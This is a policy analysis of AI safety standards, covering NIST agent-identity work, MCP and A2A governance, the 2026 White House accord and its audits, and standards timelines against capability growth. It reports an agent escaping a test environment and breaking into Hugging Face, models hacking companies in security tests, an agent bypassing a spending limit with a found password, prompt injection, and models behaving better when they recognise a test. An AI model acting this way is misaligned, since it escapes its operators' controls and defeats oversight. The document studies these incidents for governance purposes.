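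The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The description of Galluzzo's November talk still called the laboratory's project "planned".

NIST has published several documents on agents since the launch, some of them from related projects. The August blog post drew on the responses to the concept paper. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which the laboratory had intended to use in its project. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST is also developing security controls for single agents and groups of agents.

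The October guidance on incidents deals most directly with AI safety. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices from NIST's CAISI (by then called CAISSI) and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but deployers may use it too. It advises limiting each agent to the access it needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes.

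They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The suite booking would not count, because the hidden text was an instruction from an attacker. But it would probably be a control incident if the office agent found a colleague's password and used it to get around the £600 limit.

All of these documents are guidance or commentary. Almost ten months after its launch, the initiative does not seem to have produced a draft standard for agents.

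### Would the protocols count as consensus standards?

Circular A-119 requires a process with all five attributes: openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) comes closest on openness. Anyone can propose a change, the specification is free to read, and contributors can earn maintainer status through a published series of roles called the "Contributor Ladder". A newcomer still needs a sponsor for a proposal, just as an expert with a new idea for SC 42 needs a national body or liaison organisation to put it forward.

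The Model Context Protocol (MCP) probably doesn't meet the balance requirement for voluntary consensus standards. The project gives maintainer positions to individuals instead of companies, partly to prevent "capture by any single organization". But two people from the same company can veto decisions and choose the other decision-makers. The rules also reserve no place for consumers, deployers or safety researchers.

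The project does better on due process. It publishes its procedures, and maintainers must record their decisions and the supporting discussions on a shared chat server, so an outsider can often learn more about why a proposal failed than about why SC 42 changed a clause. However, some channels may be private, and changes to the governance rules require only a five-day comment period.

MCP also has an appeals procedure, but it is not impartial. If a working group's leader closes a proposal, its author may appeal to the Core Maintainers, according to the Model Context Protocol rules. If the Core Maintainers reject it, the author has no independent body to appeal to.

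MCP's rules do not require consensus, though its maintainers may often reach general agreement in practice. The Core Maintainers can decide by vote, and a Lead Maintainer can block a change that everyone else supports.

A2A divides control more evenly, since no company has more than one of the eight seats. But all eight companies sell technology, and airlines, hotels and travellers have no seat, although they would bear many of the costs of a bad booking. The committee therefore probably fails the balance requirement, which alone would disqualify A2A.

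Neither protocol would count as a voluntary consensus standard today, but a federal agency could still use either, because the Circular allows private standards where no suitable consensus standard exists. Either protocol could also become a consensus standard later. The Linux Foundation took OpenChain, a specification on open-source licences, through JTC 1's route for publicly available specifications, and it became ISO/IEC 5230 in 2020.

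### Adoption before consensus

Supporters of adopting protocols first can point to their speed. A Model Context Protocol extension for events was submitted on 5 October 2026 and finished within two months. The proposal that servers no longer have to remember sessions dates from June 2025 and reached users 13 months later. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from project plan to publication, although writing a whole standard is a larger job than changing an existing protocol.

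Working code also exposes problems that a committee might miss. Developers redesigned how MCP handles sessions after learning from large deployments that sessions were hard to manage. Before the project finalises a change to the protocol's behaviour, someone must supply a test that checks whether software follows it. Few of SC 42's documents come with similar tests.

A widely used protocol also gives companies a clear choice. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) finds that companies are unsure which of the many AI frameworks and standards to follow. Developers can quickly find out whether two agents connect, but they may never learn whether a management standard made their company safer.

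The main argument against putting adoption first is that early decisions become hard to reverse. MCP had been in use for 20 months before its maintainers made the check against mix-up attacks compulsory. Under a policy introduced in July 2026, they must also wait at least 12 months after announcing a feature's retirement before removing it. The wait protects companies that built products on the feature, but it also keeps badly designed features in use for longer.

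The July revision shows that MCP's maintainers can still make large changes, and formal review would not necessarily have caught its early weaknesses. SC 42's review missed an apparent mistake in ISO/IEC 24029-2. But each new server makes the next major change to MCP harder, and NIST could unintentionally add to this difficulty. Booth and colleagues state that naming a product does not imply endorsement, but if their laboratory builds its example system on MCP, many companies will probably copy it.

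Suppose the maintainers required every permission to spend money to include a limit. This would have affected almost nobody when MCP launched, but now it could break thousands of existing tools. The maintainers would therefore be tempted to make the limit optional. Careful companies would use it, but the company whose office agent arranged the £900 trip might well not.

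## The White House accord of 2026: safety controls without a standards body

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent began with companies that wanted their products to work together. In 2026 the White House also went directly to AI companies, but for safety commitments. It wrote a framework for testing frontier models, then persuaded six companies to sign an accord on internal controls and audits. No standards body is known to have taken part in the framework or the accord.

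### The June order and the unpublished framework

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine frontier models before release. The order created a voluntary 30-day review, mainly for the models most capable of cyberattacks, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). It gave the government no power to approve or block a launch.

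Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that by 2 July officials were negotiating with companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines, and clarify who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad. "Standards" here meant terms agreed between the government and the developers.

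On 3 August the White House said it had finished the testing framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government had classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The government had not classified the framework itself, but did not publish it either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure how well a model can hack. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies during security tests. CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September.

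Keeping test questions secret keeps them out of training data and avoids showing attackers what works. These are good reasons to hide the questions, but they don't justify hiding the rules for grading answers, reporting results and handling disagreements. NIST's public draft on automated benchmarks covers those subjects.

### The accord's four layers

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, hosts the one-page text and a separate page of signatures.

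Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. Suppose a developer tests an agent on computers that should have no internet connection, but a technician configures them wrongly and the agent contacts an outside server. The layers should work like this:

1. **Internal controls.** Monitoring software detects the connection and stops the test.
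2. **Internal team.** Staff check that the software was running, that it raised the alarm, and that somebody fixed the configuration.
3. **External auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they found.

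The internal controls should also cover cyber, biological and chemical risks during both training and deployment. The accord is more specific about risks than ISO/IEC 42001, which names no dangerous capabilities, but much less specific about procedure. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has to justify each control it leaves out, and the accord has no known equivalent requirement.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow, and its supporters disagree about how much more is needed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as sufficient.

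### What is due by January

The accord set no dates. Trump gave the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the task force's working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

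On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced the first deadlines. The table follows the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
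| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Board committee |

The fourth commitment concerns "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company adopts these rules for itself, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different documents, none of which would be a voluntary consensus standard.

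The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to use. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The committee may therefore have no audit report at its first meeting, and only a few days' experience of the new standards.

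### The five attributes

Neither document came out of a process that would satisfy Circular A-119.

| Attribute | Accord | Testing framework |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | The text is public, but there is no sign that the public could comment on a draft | Three developers reviewed a draft, and the text was still unpublished on 10 September |
| Balance | Only AI companies and the president signed | The only known outside reviewers were developers |
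| Due process | No known procedure for handling objections | No known procedure for handling objections |
| Appeals | None known | None known |
| Consensus | All six companies agreed | The White House settled the text after showing companies a draft |

The accord does best on consensus, since the six companies agreed unanimously and the Circular requires only general agreement. But a few invited companies can agree more easily than a committee where a customer, a rival or a safety researcher can object. Under the Circular, participants should also consider objections fairly, and people who never saw a draft could not raise any.

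This does not make either document improper. The Circular does not stop the government from seeking voluntary commitments. The framework looks more like a government-unique standard, because the government wrote it for its own testing programme. The Circular's preference for consensus standards would still have had little effect, because SC 42 has published no test of hacking ability that officials could have used. The thresholds may also be decisions about acceptable risk, which the Circular leaves to agencies.

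Process will matter more in the next stage, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If they publish drafts and invite other groups, the meetings could begin to resemble a standards body. If not, the companies will work like a small consortium whose members write the safety rules for their own products. Even Updegrove, who defended consortia, thought safety standards might warrant strict rules on balancing participants' interests.

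### The research behind them

Neither document is easy to connect to particular research. The accord's four layers look like ordinary corporate auditing, in which some people run a control, others check it and directors oversee both. Its provision on models that hack or access systems in unintended ways followed a series of incidents at companies that signed the accord. The incidents are evidence of a problem, but they do not show which controls would have prevented it.

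The framework must involve some technical work, because somebody had to choose or write the hacking tests. But because the benchmarks are classified, outside researchers cannot tell whether the tests draw on published methods or repeat known mistakes. By contrast, readers of ISO/IEC 24029-3 can trace CheckList from the bibliography to the original paper.

The clearest request for scientific advice came after the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability", which is the topic closest to the accord's subject. If the report takes the full 120 days, it will arrive 12 days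 after the companies' internal standards are due.

### What an auditor would test against

An auditor checks what a company does against a set of criteria. Financial auditors use published accounting rules that also apply to the company's competitors. Frontier AI has no such common criteria, so the auditor may have to use the company's own internal standards.

When auditors check each company against its own standard, a company with weaker protection can get a better report. Suppose Company A's standard requires software to stop an agent within five minutes of an unauthorised internet connection, while Company B's requires an engineer to read the connection logs once a week. An agent gets online at each company. Company A's software takes 20 minutes to stop it, so the auditor reports a failure. Company B's engineer finds the connection six days later, during the weekly check, and the auditor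 reports that the control worked.

The auditor could also test a control directly. For example, it might add 200 simulated break-ins to an agent's logs and find that the monitoring software catches 184 of them, or 92%. This is more informative than checking whether the software was switched on, but somebody still has to decide whether 92% is enough. The figure also depends on how well the simulated break-ins are disguised, so an auditor using easy examples could report 99% for the same software.

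Alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends, is harder to audit. According to the White House statement, the new controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". An auditor can confirm that a company runs its alignment tests every month and acts on the results, but can't easily confirm that the tests measure alignment well, because researchers have no agreed measure of it and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

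Auditors could borrow criteria from elsewhere. ISO/IEC 42001 would let them check whether a company assigns responsibility and reviews its risks, but not whether a model is too dangerous to release. NIST's October guidance on control incidents is more relevant to hacking, which the accord addresses, but it is advice, so an auditor would have to turn each practice into a criterion that can be checked.

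Commercial schemes are another option. The AICPA, which represents American accountants, and AIUC, which offers a certification for AI agents, have announced a joint service that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. But customers will not be able to compare the six companies' audits unless all six use the same criteria.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

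Auditors have complained about the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Desai's main example is a firm that reviews controls it helped to design. The December deadlines make this more likely, because a company that has hired an auditor but has only a month left to write its standards may well ask the auditor to help write them. An audit's scope might also be too narrow, covering only the models a company sells and missing a more capable one that its own researchers use every day.

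Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to outside quality checks. Desai also argues that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence, as neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

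Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes the other published complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms could gain from rules that favour established auditors. Such rules could also exclude small research groups that know frontier models well but have never sought accreditation.

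The accord's term "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to cover an accounting firm, a university laboratory or a consultant with little experience. ISO/IEC 42006 already sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, and the companies could adopt parts of it. But meeting those requirements would not establish whether an auditor can recognise a dangerous model. No list of qualifications would remove the pressure on an auditor whose client chooses it, pays it and can replace it the next year.

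### Acting first and standardising later

The best argument for the accord is that the incidents had already happened. A standard begun in September 2026 would have been ready in November 2029 if it had taken 38 months, as ISO/IEC 42001 did. The companies have promised to have auditors, teams and basic rules in place about four months after signing.

Some of these controls also do not depend on unsettled science. A company can check that its test computers are offline, and make sure that directors hear about a break-in, without a theory of alignment. Waiting for researchers to agree on harder questions would delay simple precautions for no benefit.

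Early use could also improve a later standard. Six companies will try six sets of rules, and a committee could compare how many incidents each set caught, how many false alarms it produced and what it cost. MCP's maintainers improved their protocol in a similar way.

For that to happen, the companies have to share what they learn. Of the five commitments made in December, only the roadmap involves an announcement. None requires a company to publish its standards or audit reports, which a committee would need to read.

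The temporary arrangement also risks becoming permanent. The companies are writing their own minimum standards and have reason to choose ones they can meet. Once they have built systems and hired auditors to fit those rules, they will probably resist stricter ones. Officials who share Sacks's view may see no need for anything more. At its October meeting the task force discussed no new laws or rules, although the White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

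There seems to be no public plan to hand the audit criteria to NIST or a standards body. NIST's expertise may reach the task force informally, since ABC News said in November that CAISI staff were reporting to the White House. A formal handover would not be difficult to design. The companies could give NIST their internal standards, with sensitive details removed, and NIST could base a zero draft on what those standards have in common. Its existing guidance on control incidents is a suitable starting point.

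Congress could instead give NIST's testing centre, CAISI, a role by law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes turning the "emerging consensus" in state laws into a federal framework. Its main measure would be compulsory CAISI evaluation of frontier models before release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI would need criteria for these evaluations, and under Circular A-119 it would have to prefer a suitable consensus standard if one existed.

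The institute criticises the proposal because CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI could keep up with new models. On CAISI's current budget, developers might often be free to release a model before its evaluation was finished.

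## How long the process takes compared with frontier AI

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to have basic controls in place about four months later. Standards bodies usually need years to cover an AI safety topic. Some of that time passes before a formal project starts, and some while a committee drafts and votes. A faster committee can shorten only the drafting and voting.

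### The wait before a project and the time in committee

The table gives the main dates for eight topics. A "pre-standard text" is NIST guidance, a technical report or a similar document that a committee could build on. The wait is the time from the first research to the start of a formal project.

| Topic | First research | First pre-standard text | Project start | Publication | Wait | Time in committee |
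|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI management (ISO/IEC 42001) | No single paper | April 2020, justification study | October 2020 | December 2023 | 6 months from the study | 38 months |
| Robustness, formal methods (ISO/IEC 24029-2) | 2013 | March 2021, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Before July 2022 | August 2023 | Up to 9 years | More than 12 months |
| Robustness, statistical methods (ISO/IEC 24029-3) | 2016 | March 2021, the same report | August 2023 | Still a draft in June 2026 | 7 years | At least 34 months |
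| Verification and validation (ISO/IEC 42119-3) | 2017 | March 2021, the same report | By July 2022 | Second final draft in February 2026 | Up to 5 years | At least 43 months |
| AI security (ISO/IEC 27090) | 2013 | March 2021, the same report | 2022 | October 2026 | About 9 years | About 4 years |
| Documentation of models and data | March 2018 | September 2025, NIST outline | None yet | None | More than 8 years so far | None |
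| Uplift from dangerous capabilities | 2024 | 2026, NIST draft | None known | None | About 2 years or more so far | None |
| Agent protocols and identity | November 2024, release of MCP | February 2026, NIST concept paper | None known | None | 2 years so far | None |

In most of the cases that began with research, the wait before a committee started work was longer than the work itself. Researchers reported adversarial examples in 2013, and the security standard that covers them came out 13 years later. If the committee had worked twice as fast, the whole process would still have taken about 11 years.

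The management standard is the exception because SC 42 did not have to wait for laboratory results. It adapted a format that ISO already used for quality and information security.

The wait depends partly on which paper counts as the first. The earliest entry in the bibliography of ISO/IEC 24029-3 is from 2016, but the CheckList method the document uses dates from 2020. The wait is seven years counting from 2016, or about three counting from CheckList.

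Some waiting is also useful. Companies following a standard written in 2015 might have installed a defence against adversarial examples, only for researchers to break it soon after.

That excuse is weaker for documentation, because large companies were already piloting datasheets five years before NIST launched its zero drafts project. The proposals lacked somebody to turn them into a text and take it to a standards body.

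### ISO/IEC 27090 and four years of drafting

ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on attacks against AI systems. SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security, began work on it in 2022, according to the *ISO/IEC 27090* page on ISO27001security, a consultancy's website.

Comments on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC CD 27090*. National bodies finished voting on the next draft almost 16 months later, on 10 July 2025, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 27090*, an entry by the Serbian national body, ISS. ISO registered the final draft on 12 March 2026 (ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*) and published the standard seven months later, on 14 October (ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026). A final ballot normally lasts eight weeks, so other steps took up most of those seven months.

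The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning (tampering with a model or its training data), evasion (inputs that mislead a model), model theft, and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on what the attack is, what damage it could do, and how to detect and limit it, according to ISO27001security.

Prompt injection is a problem for language models, which came into wide use after the project started. The committee could evidently update the text during the project, so the contents are newer than the start date suggests.

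But the overall scope was harder to change. The standard covers deliberate attacks that would worry an AI system's owner, and largely leaves out design flaws, accidents, insiders, and criminals who use AI to attack others. ISO27001security's 2026 commentary, *AI security standard 27090*, criticises this narrow focus and notes that the project began the year ChatGPT appeared. It also concedes that standardising such a fast-moving field is extremely difficult, and puts the usual time for an ISO standard at "about 3+ years".

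The standard's scope may have narrowed during drafting. The committee draft was about "security threats and failures", while the published version is about "security threats and compromises". The new wording may exclude accidental failures, because "compromises" suggests an attacker.

### How far AI moves during one project

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a measure that makes the comparison possible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model should complete successfully half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

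In METR's original data, from March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). More recent estimates put the doubling time at roughly four months. That figure appears in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report on insurance for AI agents, and in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026).

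The number of doublings during a standards project is the length of the project divided by the doubling time:

doublings = project length ÷ doubling time

The horizon grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings during the project. An 18-month project with a four-month doubling time spans 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. The table compares ISO's shortest and longest tracks.

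| Project length | Doublings at 4 months each | Growth in horizon | Doublings at 7 months each | Growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 | 23 times | 2.6 | 6 times |
| 36 months | 9 | 512 times | 5.1 | 35 times |

Suppose a committee starts developing a standard test of hacking ability when the best model has a 30-minute horizon. It chooses tasks that take an expert between ten minutes and eight hours, so the test is hard for that model. If the horizon doubles every four months and ISO publishes the test after 18 months, the best model's horizon will be more than 11 hours by then. That is longer than the hardest task, so the test will already be close to saturation.

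On the 36-month track, the horizon would reach 256 hours, or 32 working days. Writing tasks that long is expensive, and so is paying experts to attempt them. By January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

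METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. No existing test could confirm the 512-fold figure, so it is an extrapolation.

METR published two versions of its task suite and a further update in the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. A standards committee on the shortest track would have finished one document in about that time.

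### How much weight the comparison can bear

The trend seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because one plausible kind of systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

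A 10% error in the doubling time still has a large effect over three years. The horizon grows about 1,000 times in 36 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and about 290 times if it doubles every 4.4 months. Either would be far more growth than a committee could plan for when it started.

However, doublings vary in difficulty, so counting them can't show how much harder the work became. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

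METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, such as designing new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. Testing committees also design evaluations, so they could not yet expect good results from giving that work to AI.

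The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That rise took 13 months, while ISO's shortest track takes 18.

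Neither measure shows what share of a standard goes out of date. Models could become 500 times better at long tasks without affecting a clause that requires a company to name the person responsible for safety, though that improvement might make a clause that lists suitable tests useless. The comparison is most worrying for standards that depend on what models can or cannot do.

Developing ISO/IEC 42001 was also easier than developing a standard today would be, because AI was advancing more slowly. Horizons doubled about every seven months during the 38-month project, which gives between five and six doublings. At the recent pace, a project of the same length would span nine or ten.

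### Europe's missed deadlines

The EU's AI Act depends partly on standards that did not exist when it was passed. Following a standard gives a presumption of compliance with the Act only if the standard is harmonised, which means that European standards bodies wrote it at the Commission's request and the EU has referenced it in its Official Journal. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting these standards.

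The timeline below combines dates from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, due by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
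| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| September and October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC's Technical Board adopts emergency measures |
| Mid-2026 | EU lawmakers postpone the rules for high-risk AI |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk uses that the Act lists |
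| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate |

The Commission sent its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts started work while lawmakers could still change the requirements. Even so, the work was unfinished in November 2025, three months after the second deadline. The working group on data quality and bias did not expect working drafts until December, and the group on risk management was still dealing with requests to reconsider parts of its text.

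The Technical Board, which oversees European standards work for CEN and CENELEC, tried to speed things up in three ways:

- In September 2025 it stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request. The pause would last until the requested standards had been through public consultation and the experts had dealt with the comments.
- In October it allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without the usual final vote if the vote at the consultation stage was positive.
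- It also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of experts who were already active, to finish the six most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then see these drafts "for information and final comments".

According to ETUC, some experts in the working groups objected, and JTC 21's chair took their concerns into account when writing a plan to carry out the measures.

Lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives the delay in the standards as one reason. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring, now start 16 months after the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

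The extra time may not be enough. Experts agreed on the draft of the quality management standard on 14 October 2025, and publication took another year, even with the emergency measures available. By early December 2026, a year remained before the rules for listed uses begin, so any draft the experts had not yet agreed on would have to go from agreement to publication at least as quickly. As of October, the rest of the standards were still in development.

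If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", as Lewis and colleagues explain. That would be faster, but the text would be closer to a government-unique standard than to a consensus one.

Europe has not begun the formal process for frontier models. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which covers large language models, has applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards to support it. The Commission instead directs companies to a code of practice, which it presents as a comparable tool, but only harmonised standards carry the presumption of compliance.

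Europe's AI standards work had advantages that most AI safety topics lack, including a legal mandate, a fixed deadline and companies with a strong reason to want the result. The first standard still took 41 months from the request, even though it covered quality management, on which ISO has decades of experience, rather than robustness or cybersecurity.

### Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour

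Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), argue that formal standards bodies such as ISO and IEC should concentrate on well-established, or "trailing-edge", issues rather than try to keep up with frontier AI. They would leave "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models, to faster organisations.

The argument is based on 50 interviews with experts on AI standards. The interviewees were deliberately chosen for their varied positions, and included people who write formal standards, people in competing organisations such as consortia, and people in governments and companies who use the results. Outside views were needed because people who write standards have an interest in more standards. One interviewee said that some standards writers see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

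The interviews focused on fairness in large language models, which is a good example of the speed problem. Researchers have studied bias in classifiers for years and have several ways to reduce it. If a system recommends 50% of male applicants for interview and 30% of equally qualified women, the gap is easy to see. A language model, by contrast, produces text for thousands of purposes, developers update it often, and other companies build products on it. Experts have not agreed on what makes a language model fair, which is a serious obstacle in a process that requires consensus.

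Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives before settling on a division of labour.

Newer organisations could replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO had little success and the Internet Engineering Task Force wrote the standards that people use. But internet companies needed shared protocols for their products to work. Safety standards mostly protect other people, so companies have less reason to write strict ones without outside pressure. Formal bodies already have ties to governments and certification schemes that can apply this pressure.

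Formal bodies could also make more use of their faster routes, such as ISO's fast-track procedure. Roberts and Ziosi doubt this would be enough. The faster routes are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny could make it easier for companies to control the result.

They therefore recommend that formal standards set rules and processes, while partners write the detailed technical requirements. A standard for a shipping container can specify everything a manufacturer needs, but a standard for evaluating AI might require developers to test for certain hazards and let MLCommons or a government AI institute specify the current test.

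The plan for ISO/IEC 42119-8, which leaves the figures to others, already fits this division.

Fairness may be an unusually hard case, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present it as representative. Countries disagree about fairness, for moral and legal reasons that would remain even if AI stopped improving. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help a terrorist make a pathogen, so the difficulties there are mainly measurement and deciding how much risk to accept.

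### Which safety topics stay still

A formal standard needs a subject that changes little while the committee writes the text and while people use it. If drafting takes three years and the usual revision comes five years later, the subject has to stay fairly stable for about eight years.

Documentation roughly meets this test. Most of the subjects in the 2018 proposals still appear in NIST's July 2026 draft, although developers have since gone from building smile detectors to building agents that write software. Readers still want to know what a model is for, what data went into it and how well it works.

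Basic duties within a company, such as giving someone the authority to stop a release, should also last because they do not depend on the model's design. A shared format for incident reports is another good candidate, because a general field for what went wrong can cover incidents nobody has seen before.

Terminology has been less stable than one might expect for a subject that seems slow-moving. According to ETUC, by November 2025 SC 42 was planning to add terms for agents to its 2022 vocabulary, in addition to the amendment on generative AI. An amendment takes less work than a new standard, so the committee can still keep the vocabulary up to date if it expects to revise it often.

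Prompt injection will probably remain a recognisable kind of attack for years, so ISO/IEC 27090 can usefully explain it. A list of specific malicious prompts would become outdated much faster, because developers train new models to resist them and attackers write different prompts.

Tests of dangerous capabilities become outdated fastest. The hacking test in the earlier example was nearly saturated after 18 months. A test of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory may last longer, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't, and testers can repeat the comparison with each new model. But the right tasks, the cost of the trial and the result that should worry a developer could all change.

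A single topic therefore often includes both stable parts and parts that change quickly. For hacking, a committee could standardise the duty to test before release, the qualifications of the testers and the contents of the report, while a faster organisation could replace the test tasks every few months.

This arrangement fits the evidence on speed, but it leaves the most important choices outside the formal process, because whoever writes the tasks and sets the pass mark decides how safe a model has to be. When a fast-moving organisation makes those choices, the public may know little about them, as with the White House's classified benchmarks.

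Faster partners also need a reason to be strict, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could provide one. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity, and the report proposes similar organisations to write detailed standards for AI agents. Insurers that pay for accidents have a financial interest in demanding tests. However, the lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance services. Insurers may also care less about harms that their policies exclude, and Trout and colleagues expect the worst catastrophes to need government support.

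### Whether speed weakens scrutiny

Slow review does not guarantee careful review, as the apparent mistake in ISO/IEC 24029-2 suggests. A long project can even make the discussion worse if members leave and their replacements have to learn the subject.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, partly because some could not attend regularly and newcomers reopened questions that the group had almost settled. But a newcomer may reopen a question because the group got it wrong, so some of the delay may have improved the standards.

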